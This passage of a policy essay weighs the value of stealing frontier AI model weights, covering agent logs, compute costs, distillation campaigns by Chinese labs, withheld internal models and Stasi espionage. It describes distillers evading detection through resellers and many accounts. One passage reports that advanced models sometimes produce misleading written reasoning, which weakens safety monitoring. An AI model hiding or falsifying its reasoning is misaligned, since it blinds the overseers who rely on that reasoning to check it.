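AI research also has plenty of tacit knowledge. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing their results. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. Many of the gaps were missing settings for training runs. Papers also leave out most of what failed, which is expensive to rediscover. In 24,008 attempts by AI agents at research engineering tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent.

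Agents need much of this know-how in writing. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI had agents write every line of a software product, about a million lines in five months. Because knowledge in a chat thread or in somebody's head "effectively doesn't exist" to an agent, the team moved its plans, design history and records of decisions into the code repository, and turned engineers' review comments into documentation or automatic checks. The team was building ordinary software, and AI research may depend more on judgement that is hard to write down. But Liu and colleagues note that when researchers work through an agent, their instructions, intermediate results and abandoned ideas already exist as text.

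Researchers are also designing systems to keep such records deliberately. In *Symposium*, Pratt (2026) presents one for scientific communities in which agents publish their data, analyses and arguments to a permanent shared history. For each argument, agents have to state the assumptions, the reasoning and the decision it was meant to inform. Pratt wants people and later agents to be able to check the work, which becomes difficult when one agent can test hundreds of hypotheses in a day. AI labs also need to check such work, and the more useful their records are for this, the more a thief could learn from a copy.

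That last step is an inference, since no published case shows a rival catching up with the help of stolen agent logs. The nearest experimental evidence suggests a moderate benefit. Liu and colleagues reorganised research into packages containing the code, settings, raw results and, where available, failed attempts. Agents using these packages answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents that had the paper and its code. Success at reproducing the results rose much less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. On five tasks that went beyond the original work, records of past failures sped up progress but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying anything different. A frontier lab's logs would cover far more expensive experiments, so each dead end they ruled out would save a rival more money.

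The volume of stolen material is less of an obstacle than it once was. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may be unable to follow agents' long logs, but a spy agency with a few million pages of these logs could have its own agents read them. It might also train a model on the places where the lab's researchers rejected one idea and approved another, which Liu and colleagues regard as a record of what good research looks like. That would recover some of the judgement that Fuchs's documents could not convey.

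Automation may also spread know-how inside a lab. Security staff at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues of a growing concern that internal AI tools with wide access to the code might reveal restricted information to employees who aren't allowed to see it.

The weights could themselves contain some of the know-how. Banerjee suggests that if a lab trained a model on its internal documents, a thief who copied the model could extract trade secrets from it. Language models memorise some of their training text, but it is not publicly known whether any lab trains a frontier model on its most sensitive research. A lab would have good reason not to do this with a model it sells, because customers might extract the secrets too. It would have less reason to avoid it with a model only its own staff can use, so those models are the most likely to contain its know-how.

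Skill has moved from people into a tool before. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. If AI models absorb research skill in the same way, a thief who wants a lab's know-how will have to go after its weights.

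## The view that stolen weights would be worth little

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, the post that describes the trigger-phrase test, Banerjee lists the possible uses for a complete set of stolen weights and finds several of them poor. On this view, a thief would struggle to make money from the model and would learn little from it about how to build the next one. Banerjee wrote the list quickly and offers almost no data, but readers can check some of its points against open-weight models, which anyone may legally download and run.

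### Selling a stolen model

The most obvious way for a thief to make money from stolen weights would be to sell access to the model online, as its owner does. Banerjee argues that Russia, for example, could not match OpenAI's prices because it has far fewer chips and could not spread its costs over as many customers. Even a model's rightful owner can run short of chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, recounts that the Chinese developer Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

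Banerjee allows that a thief might briefly do well by stealing a model that the lab had not yet released and that offered better value than anything on sale. Banerjee expects the lab to respond by releasing its own best model and undercutting the thief, though company bureaucracy might delay this response. Such a theft could push a lab into releasing a model that it had good reasons to withhold, which would hurt the lab without earning the thief much.

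The thief could instead sell the file. Banerjee guesses that another government might pay $100 million or more, but doubts there is much of a market. Only countries trying to lead in AI would want the file, and they can already download open-weight models that are some months behind. The file would also be awkward to sell, because the first buyer could pass copies on to everyone else and each new buyer might expose the theft.

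A free model that is nearly as good on average may still be much worse at the tasks a government values. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies in July 2026. On a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, it never succeeded in running code of its own choosing, which the most capable closed models did about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is close to the one a thief would make. An intelligence service might value that difference highly, but it would have to act quickly, because the next open-weight release could remove much of it.

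Some thieves would not be after money. Activists might publish the weights because they think AI should be free to everyone, although Banerjee thinks such a group is very unlikely to be able to steal them. A state would probably not publish them, since the owner could then prove where they came from. It might retrain the model to stop refusing requests and use it for surveillance or weapons work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that companies face to deploy their models safely. Arguments about prices and resale do not apply to a government that uses the model in secret, because it needs no customers.

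### Getting it to run

Banerjee thinks a thief could work out a model's architecture from its weights, but not much else about how the developer built it. Even getting the model to run could be difficult without the owner's software. One participant in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* guessed that it might take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the design was new. Engineers had to do a fair amount of work to run Google's open-weight Gemma model properly, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

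That range is too wide to be very useful, and the participant thought the situation unrealistic anyway, because someone who can reach the weights can probably take important parts of the code too. Banerjee agrees. Taking the code solves the thief's practical problem, but it also supports the sceptics' view, since much of the theft's value might then come from the code.

The thief also needs chips. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, call possession of the weights "necessary but not sufficient". They are writing about countries that want an open-weight model to fall back on in case they lose access to American models, but a thief would have the same problem. Their example is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file). Its developer recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, which are chips built for AI.

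However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends that figure for running the model efficiently, and a thief could manage with less. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, a guide for companies serving the model, has versions for 16 to 48 chips. AMD (2026) loaded the whole 1.56-terabyte file onto a single server with eight AMD chips and had the model answer 1,319 school maths problems to check that it worked. AMD's settings let the server handle up to 64 requests at once but limited each to about 16,000 tokens, which is too short for much agent work. AMD made no claims about speed.

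In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guessed that a model of 8 trillion parameters, perhaps the size of Anthropic's Mythos, would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of around $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. It argued that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. That is a real obstacle for a criminal gang or a group of activists. A government would pay less than $4 million a year, which is trivial compared with the hundreds of millions the model might be worth to it.

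Chips matter more to a thief who wants to run a stolen model on a large scale, for example to search through all the software that a rival country uses. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper in favour of tighter controls on chip exports, cites an estimate that the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will be 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in those controls, but few people dispute that China is short of advanced chips. The shortage would limit how widely China could use a stolen model but would hardly stop China from using one, since even 4% of Nvidia's output is far more than a few copies need.

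A shortage of chips can make weights more attractive, because running a leading model takes much less hardware than creating one. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster, the normal unit for frontier work, at $3 billion to $5 billion. They estimate that a country could build enough capacity to run existing models for its government and critical infrastructure for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, AI labs spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. A developer that steals a finished model skips the experiments behind it, although it will have to run its own to build the next one. A developer that steals only a training recipe still needs enough chips to use it.

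### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model falls behind as its rivals improve. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that a determined state can always build last year's model. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million to match two years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

The thief also loses time copying the file, finding the chips and getting the software working. In the earlier invented example, theft broke even at a lag of 5 months. If the thief needs 3 months to put the model to use, theft saves it 3 fewer months, and the break-even lag rises to 8 months. Theft would then not be worthwhile for a follower that is 7 months behind.

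In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of an AI race between the United States and China, China steals the weights of a model called Agent-2 but not those of its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. One of the writers later explained that the choice had been a toss-up. China was only two or three months behind by then, so it had little to gain from another theft, and the American side could quickly make one much harder and slower. In the story, the leading American company closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that copying the ten-terabyte Agent-3 would take more than three months. By then, China would probably have built a model that was as good.

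One researcher who commented on the scenario before publication was not convinced, and thought that China would probably have stolen the weights again, partly because leading models might become smaller and therefore quicker to copy. The argument also depends heavily on the short lag. In the invented example, a follower a year behind could lose 3 months to delays and still come out $160 million ahead.

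A stolen model's ageing matters less to a thief that can get what it wants quickly. Anthropic argues that a government could start using a new military or hacking capability within weeks of getting the model that provides it. Its best evidence comes from defenders: with access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An intelligence service that had stolen the model first could have looked for the same bugs and used them until someone fixed them. Any secrets it collected with the model might have stayed useful for years, even after the model itself was out of date.

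Banerjee makes a related exception for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, since a lagging country could use it to develop better models of its own.

### One chance to steal

Banerjee says a thief might get only one chance, because a lab that discovered a theft would tighten its security. That would be a reason not to steal a model only slightly better than what the thief already has. But Banerjee would not be surprised if attackers got many chances, because security is so difficult.

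Whether the lab discovers the theft depends partly on what the thief does with the model. If the thief offers it to the public, the lab can try the model's secret trigger phrase and may get proof. The lab can't run this test when a government keeps the model on a closed network, so it would have to notice the intrusion itself or hear about it from its own country's intelligence agencies. A government that uses the model in secret therefore avoids the easiest form of detection, and it doesn't need customers.

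Experience with distillation suggests that getting caught is not much of a deterrent by itself. Distillers are easier to catch than a secret user of stolen weights, because they need accounts with the company they are copying and usually sell the resulting model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies publicly named six Chinese distillers in September 2026. An article in Just Security argues that AI companies' technical defences have not changed the incentive to distil and will not deter Chinese labs. Weight theft would probably bring a harsher response than distillation has, but only if someone could prove it.

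If attackers get only one chance, they have a reason to save it. In the invented example, the expected profit rises from $80 million when the lab is 7 months ahead to $280 million when it is 12 months ahead. An attacker that expected the lab's lead to grow to 12 months would do better to wait, unless it thought the lab was likely to improve its security in the meantime. Having only one chance could therefore protect today's product models while making a later attack on a much better model more likely. An attacker might also break in early and stay hidden until the lab had a model worth stealing.

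### Protecting only the weights

Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that stolen weights can be valuable, and that some models, though not all, will always need strong protection. If weights were worth little, labs could guard them lightly and put the effort into something else. The essay dates from early 2025, when many people believed that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model for a few million dollars. Brundage replies that the total cost was far higher, and that DeepSeek too would eventually be training models that cost hundreds of millions or billions. Even if DeepSeek's R1 model had partly relied on distillation, it still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, so some attackers would still want the weights themselves.

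Brundage uses "security doomers" to mean people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage takes the second worry seriously. Security equipment and staff cost money, but the lost time matters more. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing research into compartments means fewer people look at each problem. A company could not accept measures that halved its speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. American labs also could not require security clearances for everyone, because they depend on too many foreign researchers.

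Brundage therefore gives up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, which people can remember and pass on in a sentence or two, and concentrates on the weights. The file is huge, and almost nobody needs to handle it directly. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions and get answers, so a lab can allow that traffic while making it very hard to move the file out of the data centre. Companies that issue internet security certificates already use similar protection for their most valuable cryptographic keys, which people all over the world rely on but hardly anyone needs to handle.

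Prioritizing weights in security spending is compatible with RAND's view that research insights may be worth more than any single model. The less valuable asset can still be the better one to spend money on if the money protects it much more effectively, and RAND notes that weights are easier to keep in one secure place than insights are.

Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. That target makes sense against a thief that could build the model itself, but a developer without enough chips may be unable to recreate it at any price until months later. The value of those months is a better guide to how much security a lab needs. In the invented example, a follower 7 months behind would give up on stealing the model if security cut its chance of success from 40% to below about 29%, so the protection could be far from perfect and still deter it.

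States are harder to discourage. Brundage mentions that the Stuxnet attack, which sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, reportedly cost about $1 billion. If a government valued a model at $5 billion, an attempt with only a 5% chance of success would be worth $250 million to it on average, which is more than the attempt would cost at $200 million.

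## Whether papers, departures and distillation are carrying less

The substitution argument depends on evidence that other channels are closing. Distillation is well documented because American companies and agencies wrote about it at length in 2026. The public record on papers and hiring consists mostly of news reports and lawsuits.

### What the leaders still publish

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results at length but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Google DeepMind stayed more open for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that its researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

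Delaying a paper by six months does little harm to a follower two years behind, since it has plenty of older papers to learn from. The delay matters more to a follower three or four months behind, which will probably have found the method on its own, or a way around it, by the time the paper appears. Counting papers would reveal little about this, because a lab can publish as many as before and leave out the few that would help a competitor.

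Chinese labs have been much more open about their methods. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 explained how the company trained the model by reinforcement learning and described two approaches that failed. Chinese labs were still publishing in July 2026, when Moonshot released a technical report on its best model, Kimi K3. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. Of the eight from 2023 and 2024, six came from Meta or Mistral and two from DeepSeek. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine came from Chinese labs and one from OpenAI.

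None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full recipe for its training data. Distillation usually happens at the data stage, so a developer that had trained on a competitor's answers would have an extra reason to keep its recipe private.

A trailing developer in China can therefore still read a great deal, though most of the recent detail describes other Chinese models. Followers can use it to keep up with one another, but they learn little from it about recent discoveries at OpenAI or Anthropic.

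### Staff who change jobs

American labs have less control over their staff than over their papers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets in their heads to a new employer or country. California, where most of the leading labs are, has voided most non-compete agreements since 1872.

In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several researchers from its competitors for a new laboratory. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI and became the laboratory's chief scientist. Chinese companies also recruit from American laboratories. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. In February 2026 so many people were leaving Elon Musk's xAI that Axios' *AI+* newsletter (2026) opened with a joke about keeping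 track of them. Not every departure helps a competitor, since an Anthropic researcher who resigned that week planned to write poetry.

Where the law lets them, labs slow the spread of knowledge to competitors through departing staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had agreements that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year. After a year away, engineers still have their skills but know little about their former lab's current models.

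In California, a lab's main legal recourse is a trade-secret suit. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and in September it sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026, finding that xAI had alleged misconduct by its former employees but not by OpenAI. Suits like these discourage engineers from taking files but hardly affect ordinary hiring.

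China has also restricted this channel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The aim was presumably to keep Chinese know-how in China, but researchers who cannot attend American conferences, or work at an American lab and later return, also learn less from Americans.

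Hiring exposes more of a lab's private work than the other lawful channels do. A paper contains only what the lab chose to reveal, and a distiller sees only the outputs of models the lab sells access to, but an engineer who resigns may have been working on an unreleased model the week before.

Automation could reduce what departing employees can teach a rival. If agents write the code, run the experiments and generate the training data, an engineer may know what the team asked for and what came back without knowing how each part works. But employees could also leave knowing more if internal AI tools show them work the lab meant to keep from them, as security staff at the labs fear. Labs do not publish how many of their people understand a complete training recipe. In OpenAI's own figures, people still set the priorities and often had to step in on longer tasks, which suggests that plenty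 of its researchers still understand the work. A lab could also deliberately limit what employees take with them by letting fewer of them see the whole method.

### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed account of how Chinese labs were using an American model. Most of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February came from one company, MiniMax, and less than 1% came from DeepSeek. In June Anthropic told the Senate about a larger campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), OpenAI had written to the House that most of the hostile distillation it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

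In a joint advisory published on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | When, according to the agencies | What it distilled, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, for R1 and V3 |
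| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and others |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, for M2 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5, for Qwen |
| StepFun | No published count | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | No published count | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

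The companies mostly wanted the reasoning, programming and tool-use skills that make a model useful as an agent. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which supplies the reward signal for reinforcement learning, and write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. MiniMax used Claude Code to help write its own software. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers to get around regional restrictions set by Anthropic and others, and cut costs by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

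The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the wording about the government is cautious, since being aware of the campaigns is very different from directing them.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not launch GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek later released updated versions under similar names, which may explain part of the confusion, but GPT-5 still launched after the period the agencies give. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's targets, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to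 download.

These slips are a reason to distrust the lists of models, but not to doubt that the campaigns happened. Anthropic said it identified the companies by tracing accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matching others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checking MiniMax's activity against its product plans. Anthropic is a competitor, so outsiders should treat its numbers as one party's account. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, adds up Anthropic's two disclosures to at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. It calls these figures allegations that nobody has independently verified.

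### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered within a day. It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (full text in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026)). It also objected to the American companies' refusal to serve China as an abuse of their market position. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance.

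None of this addressed the particulars. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the ministry did not dispute the account of how the companies had routed their requests, and neither, as far as anyone knows, did the companies. All six ignored requests for comment. The Commerce Ministry had responded in much the same way that summer, when a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Georgetown's CSET observes in the introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries routinely use distillation.

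The ministry's charge of double standards has some merit. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model it released in July 2026. Later that month Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without permission. In August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and advertised that it was trained using distillation. The difference is permission, since Moonshot gives its weights away and Anthropic does not sell access in China at all.

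### Whether the defences are working

After the February disclosure, Anthropic said it was building better detectors, checking new accounts more strictly and sharing what it knew with other labs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted that foreign models built on distillation might not hold up as such methods improved. In June the White House ordered agencies to work with companies on the problem.

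The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran from April 22 to June 5, after all but the last of these steps. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, and its 45-day total was far higher than that of the three earlier campaigns combined. Better detection may account for part of the increase, since Anthropic can count only what it finds. Distillers are hard to catch partly because they spread their traffic over many accounts. This campaign used almost 25,000, and each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send.

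Distillers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Labs can make distillation harder by banning accounts faster, but each new product gives followers something better to copy.

The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. This could do more damage than a ban, because a banned company knows it has to find another way to get access, while a company that doesn't realise its data is bad may train on it. But The Next Web warns that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

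Changes in the models may also reduce how much a distiller learns from each exchange. A distiller learns most when the teacher model shows its reasoning, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to write out reasoning that it had not displayed. Researchers told Axios that the most advanced internal models write down less of their reasoning, and sometimes produce a misleading version of it. If later products do the same, a follower could copy the answers but would learn less about how to reach them. This would help protect the models against distillation, but it worries safety researchers, who rely on the written reasoning to monitor the models.

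### How much distillation helps

Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, accepted in her testimony that Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale. But she described distillation as one part of a longer training process, mainly a way to produce training data, and concluded that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these developers' strategy came five months later and may rest on unpublished intelligence.

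The public evidence fits Toner's view better. Developers train leading models on trillions of words, so a few billion tokens of distilled answers would be well under 1% of the total. But those answers have more influence than their share suggests, because developers use them late in training, when a small amount of good data can teach a model to use tools or work through a long programming task.

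Kimi K3 illustrates the limits of distillation. Going by the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 on about June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. If Moonshot did use Fable's answers, it had about five weeks to collect them and train on them, which is far too little time to create a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It must already have built most of K3 by other means, possibly including earlier distillation, though training on Fable's answers could still have improved the finished model considerably.

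Trends over time are less informative. According to SCSP, which used Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared. It then widened to about 9 by November 2025, although several of the companies had begun distilling by then. The gap might have been even wider without distillation, so this does not show that distillation failed. SCSP says benchmark results cannot be used to separate the gains Chinese engineers made on their own from those they got by distilling.

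If Toner is right, ending distillation would slow the Chinese labs without stopping them, as Fedasiuk also expects. It would then moderately increase the incentive to steal, as long as the leaders kept selling their best models.

### Models that outsiders cannot question

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that both leading companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates over whether to release such models at all. Some favoured keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

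The best public evidence of what these models can do comes from mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

The companies had been moving in this direction for some time. Delaney and Acharya's 2025 example was a model OpenAI meant to hold back for months. In April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, OpenAI planned to offer a similar model only to a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which its staff used heavily for programming, agent work and generating data.

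Model 2 also shows why a list of unreleased models can mislead. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so a follower loses very little by not having access to a model like that. The models that employees described in November seem to be much further ahead, though those accounts are anonymous and give no measurements.

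Neither company has committed to internal-only use. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both gave safety as the reason, whereas earlier forecasts in this debate were that labs would withhold models to protect a research lead. A follower loses access either way, but the reason affects for how long. A lab that withholds a model for safety can release it once the safeguards work, while one that withholds it for advantage would release it only when it had something better.

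Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, but some of its abilities may reach them indirectly. If Anthropic trains its products partly on data that Model 2 generated, anyone who distils those products gets a weaker version of Model 2's abilities. A follower can also train on published results, such as several hundred proofs, although it can't choose the problems or ask for a million more. Mills also mentions offering the strongest models only through specialised products for business, science or mathematics, which would let customers use some of a model's abilities without querying it freely. Each of these gives outsiders less to learn from than an ordinary product does, and the lab can decide how much.

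### How far behind the followers are

The followers are not falling further behind the public frontier, as they should be if closing channels were already holding them back. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

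Raschka instead looked up the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, so the gap at release has, if anything, narrowed.

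Open models lag further behind on harder tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and other security skills. *How far behind are open models?* used private benchmarks, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and found a lag almost twice as long as on public tests.

| Estimate | Measure | Lag behind the public frontier |
|---|---|---|
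| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Security skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

These figures cover only open-weight models, most of them Chinese, so they don't represent every trailing developer. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, even though Amazon can buy chips that Moonshot cannot.

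A follower's lag behind the labs' private models is its lag behind their public models plus the gap between the two, which outsiders can't measure. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In the invented example from earlier, a follower 3 months behind would lose $80 million on average by stealing a model that is already on sale. Stealing the leader's best internal model would bring an expected profit of $40 million if that model is 3 months ahead of the one on sale, and $160 million if it is 6 months ahead.

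For models on sale, papers are the only channel that clearly carries less than before. Hiring continues, and distillation was still growing in the middle of 2026, so by the substitution argument, followers have little new reason to steal these models. For unreleased models, labs publish results but few methods, and competitors cannot distill the models directly. A competitor can still hire someone who helped build such a model and learn roughly how it works, but it has no lawful way to use the model before the lab releases it.

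## Whether blocked access has led to espionage

A developer that cannot lawfully use a competitor's model might steal it, do without it, or spend more on its own research. AI companies began withholding strong models too recently for anyone to know which response is most common, so most of the evidence comes from older technologies.

### What East Germany gained by spying

The best measurement of the value of industrial espionage comes from East Germany. The foreign branch of the Stasi, the East German secret police, kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West. The index survived the fall of the Berlin Wall only by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the informants' reports from 1970 to 1989 to study how much spying helped East German industries keep up with West German ones.

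Each entry has keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to match it to an industry. They measured each industry's total factor productivity, or how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital, in both East and West Germany. If spying worked, East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany should have narrowed more, or widened less, in the industries it stole the most information about. They also accounted for ordinary research in both countries.

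The Stasi may have sent its informants to industries that were going to improve anyway. In an early draft with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2016) account for this possibility with instrumental variables, which are influences on the amount of spying that should not affect productivity in any other way. One instrument counted only reports from informants who were already active at the start, since the Stasi could not have recruited them in response to later growth. The other used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting.

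These methods reduce the problem but do not remove it. East Germany's leaders decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computers, and they directed both money and spies towards electronics. Some of the apparent effect of spying could therefore be due to the money.

ITIF (2022), a Washington technology policy think tank, quotes the main published estimate, by Glitz and Meyersson. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of stolen information, roughly the difference between an average industry and a heavily targeted one, cut East Germany's log productivity gap with West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson also estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity had been half the West German level, for example, it would have been about 43%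 of that level without the spying. The gain was substantial, but East German productivity remained far below West Germany's.

Most of the gain came from a relatively small number of high-quality items, so most of the 189,725 items that the index lists for 1968 to 1989 must have contributed very little. If AI is similar, a thief who copied a lab's whole archive would get most of the benefit from a few documents, and the number of known break-ins would be a poor guide to how much a rival had learned.

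The gains were also largest in industries whose technology was already close to West Germany's, presumably because their engineers could use what the spies sent. This agrees with Akoto's finding that states tend to spy on countries that make products similar to their own. The best Chinese AI labs are only months behind the American ones, whereas East German chipmakers were years behind the West. The Chinese labs should therefore be able to use stolen material well, but they also have less to learn from it.

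Spying seems to have crowded out some of East Germany's own research and development, as the 2016 draft found. In an interview that OODA Loop quotes, Meyersson says of espionage, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." The historian Kristie Macrakis makes a similar point there. East German engineers successfully copied IBM's 360 mainframe, but copying stopped working when the country tried to make advanced memory chips. Some historians consider the whole effort a failure, because secrecy conflicts with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson answer that spying can reduce a country's own research and still bring a net benefit. They found that in electronics, the gap would have grown much wider without espionage.

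A Chinese lab that came to depend on theft might neglect its own research in the same way. This neglect would matter less to a lab that stole one model to get through a difficult year than to one that planned to follow the leader indefinitely.

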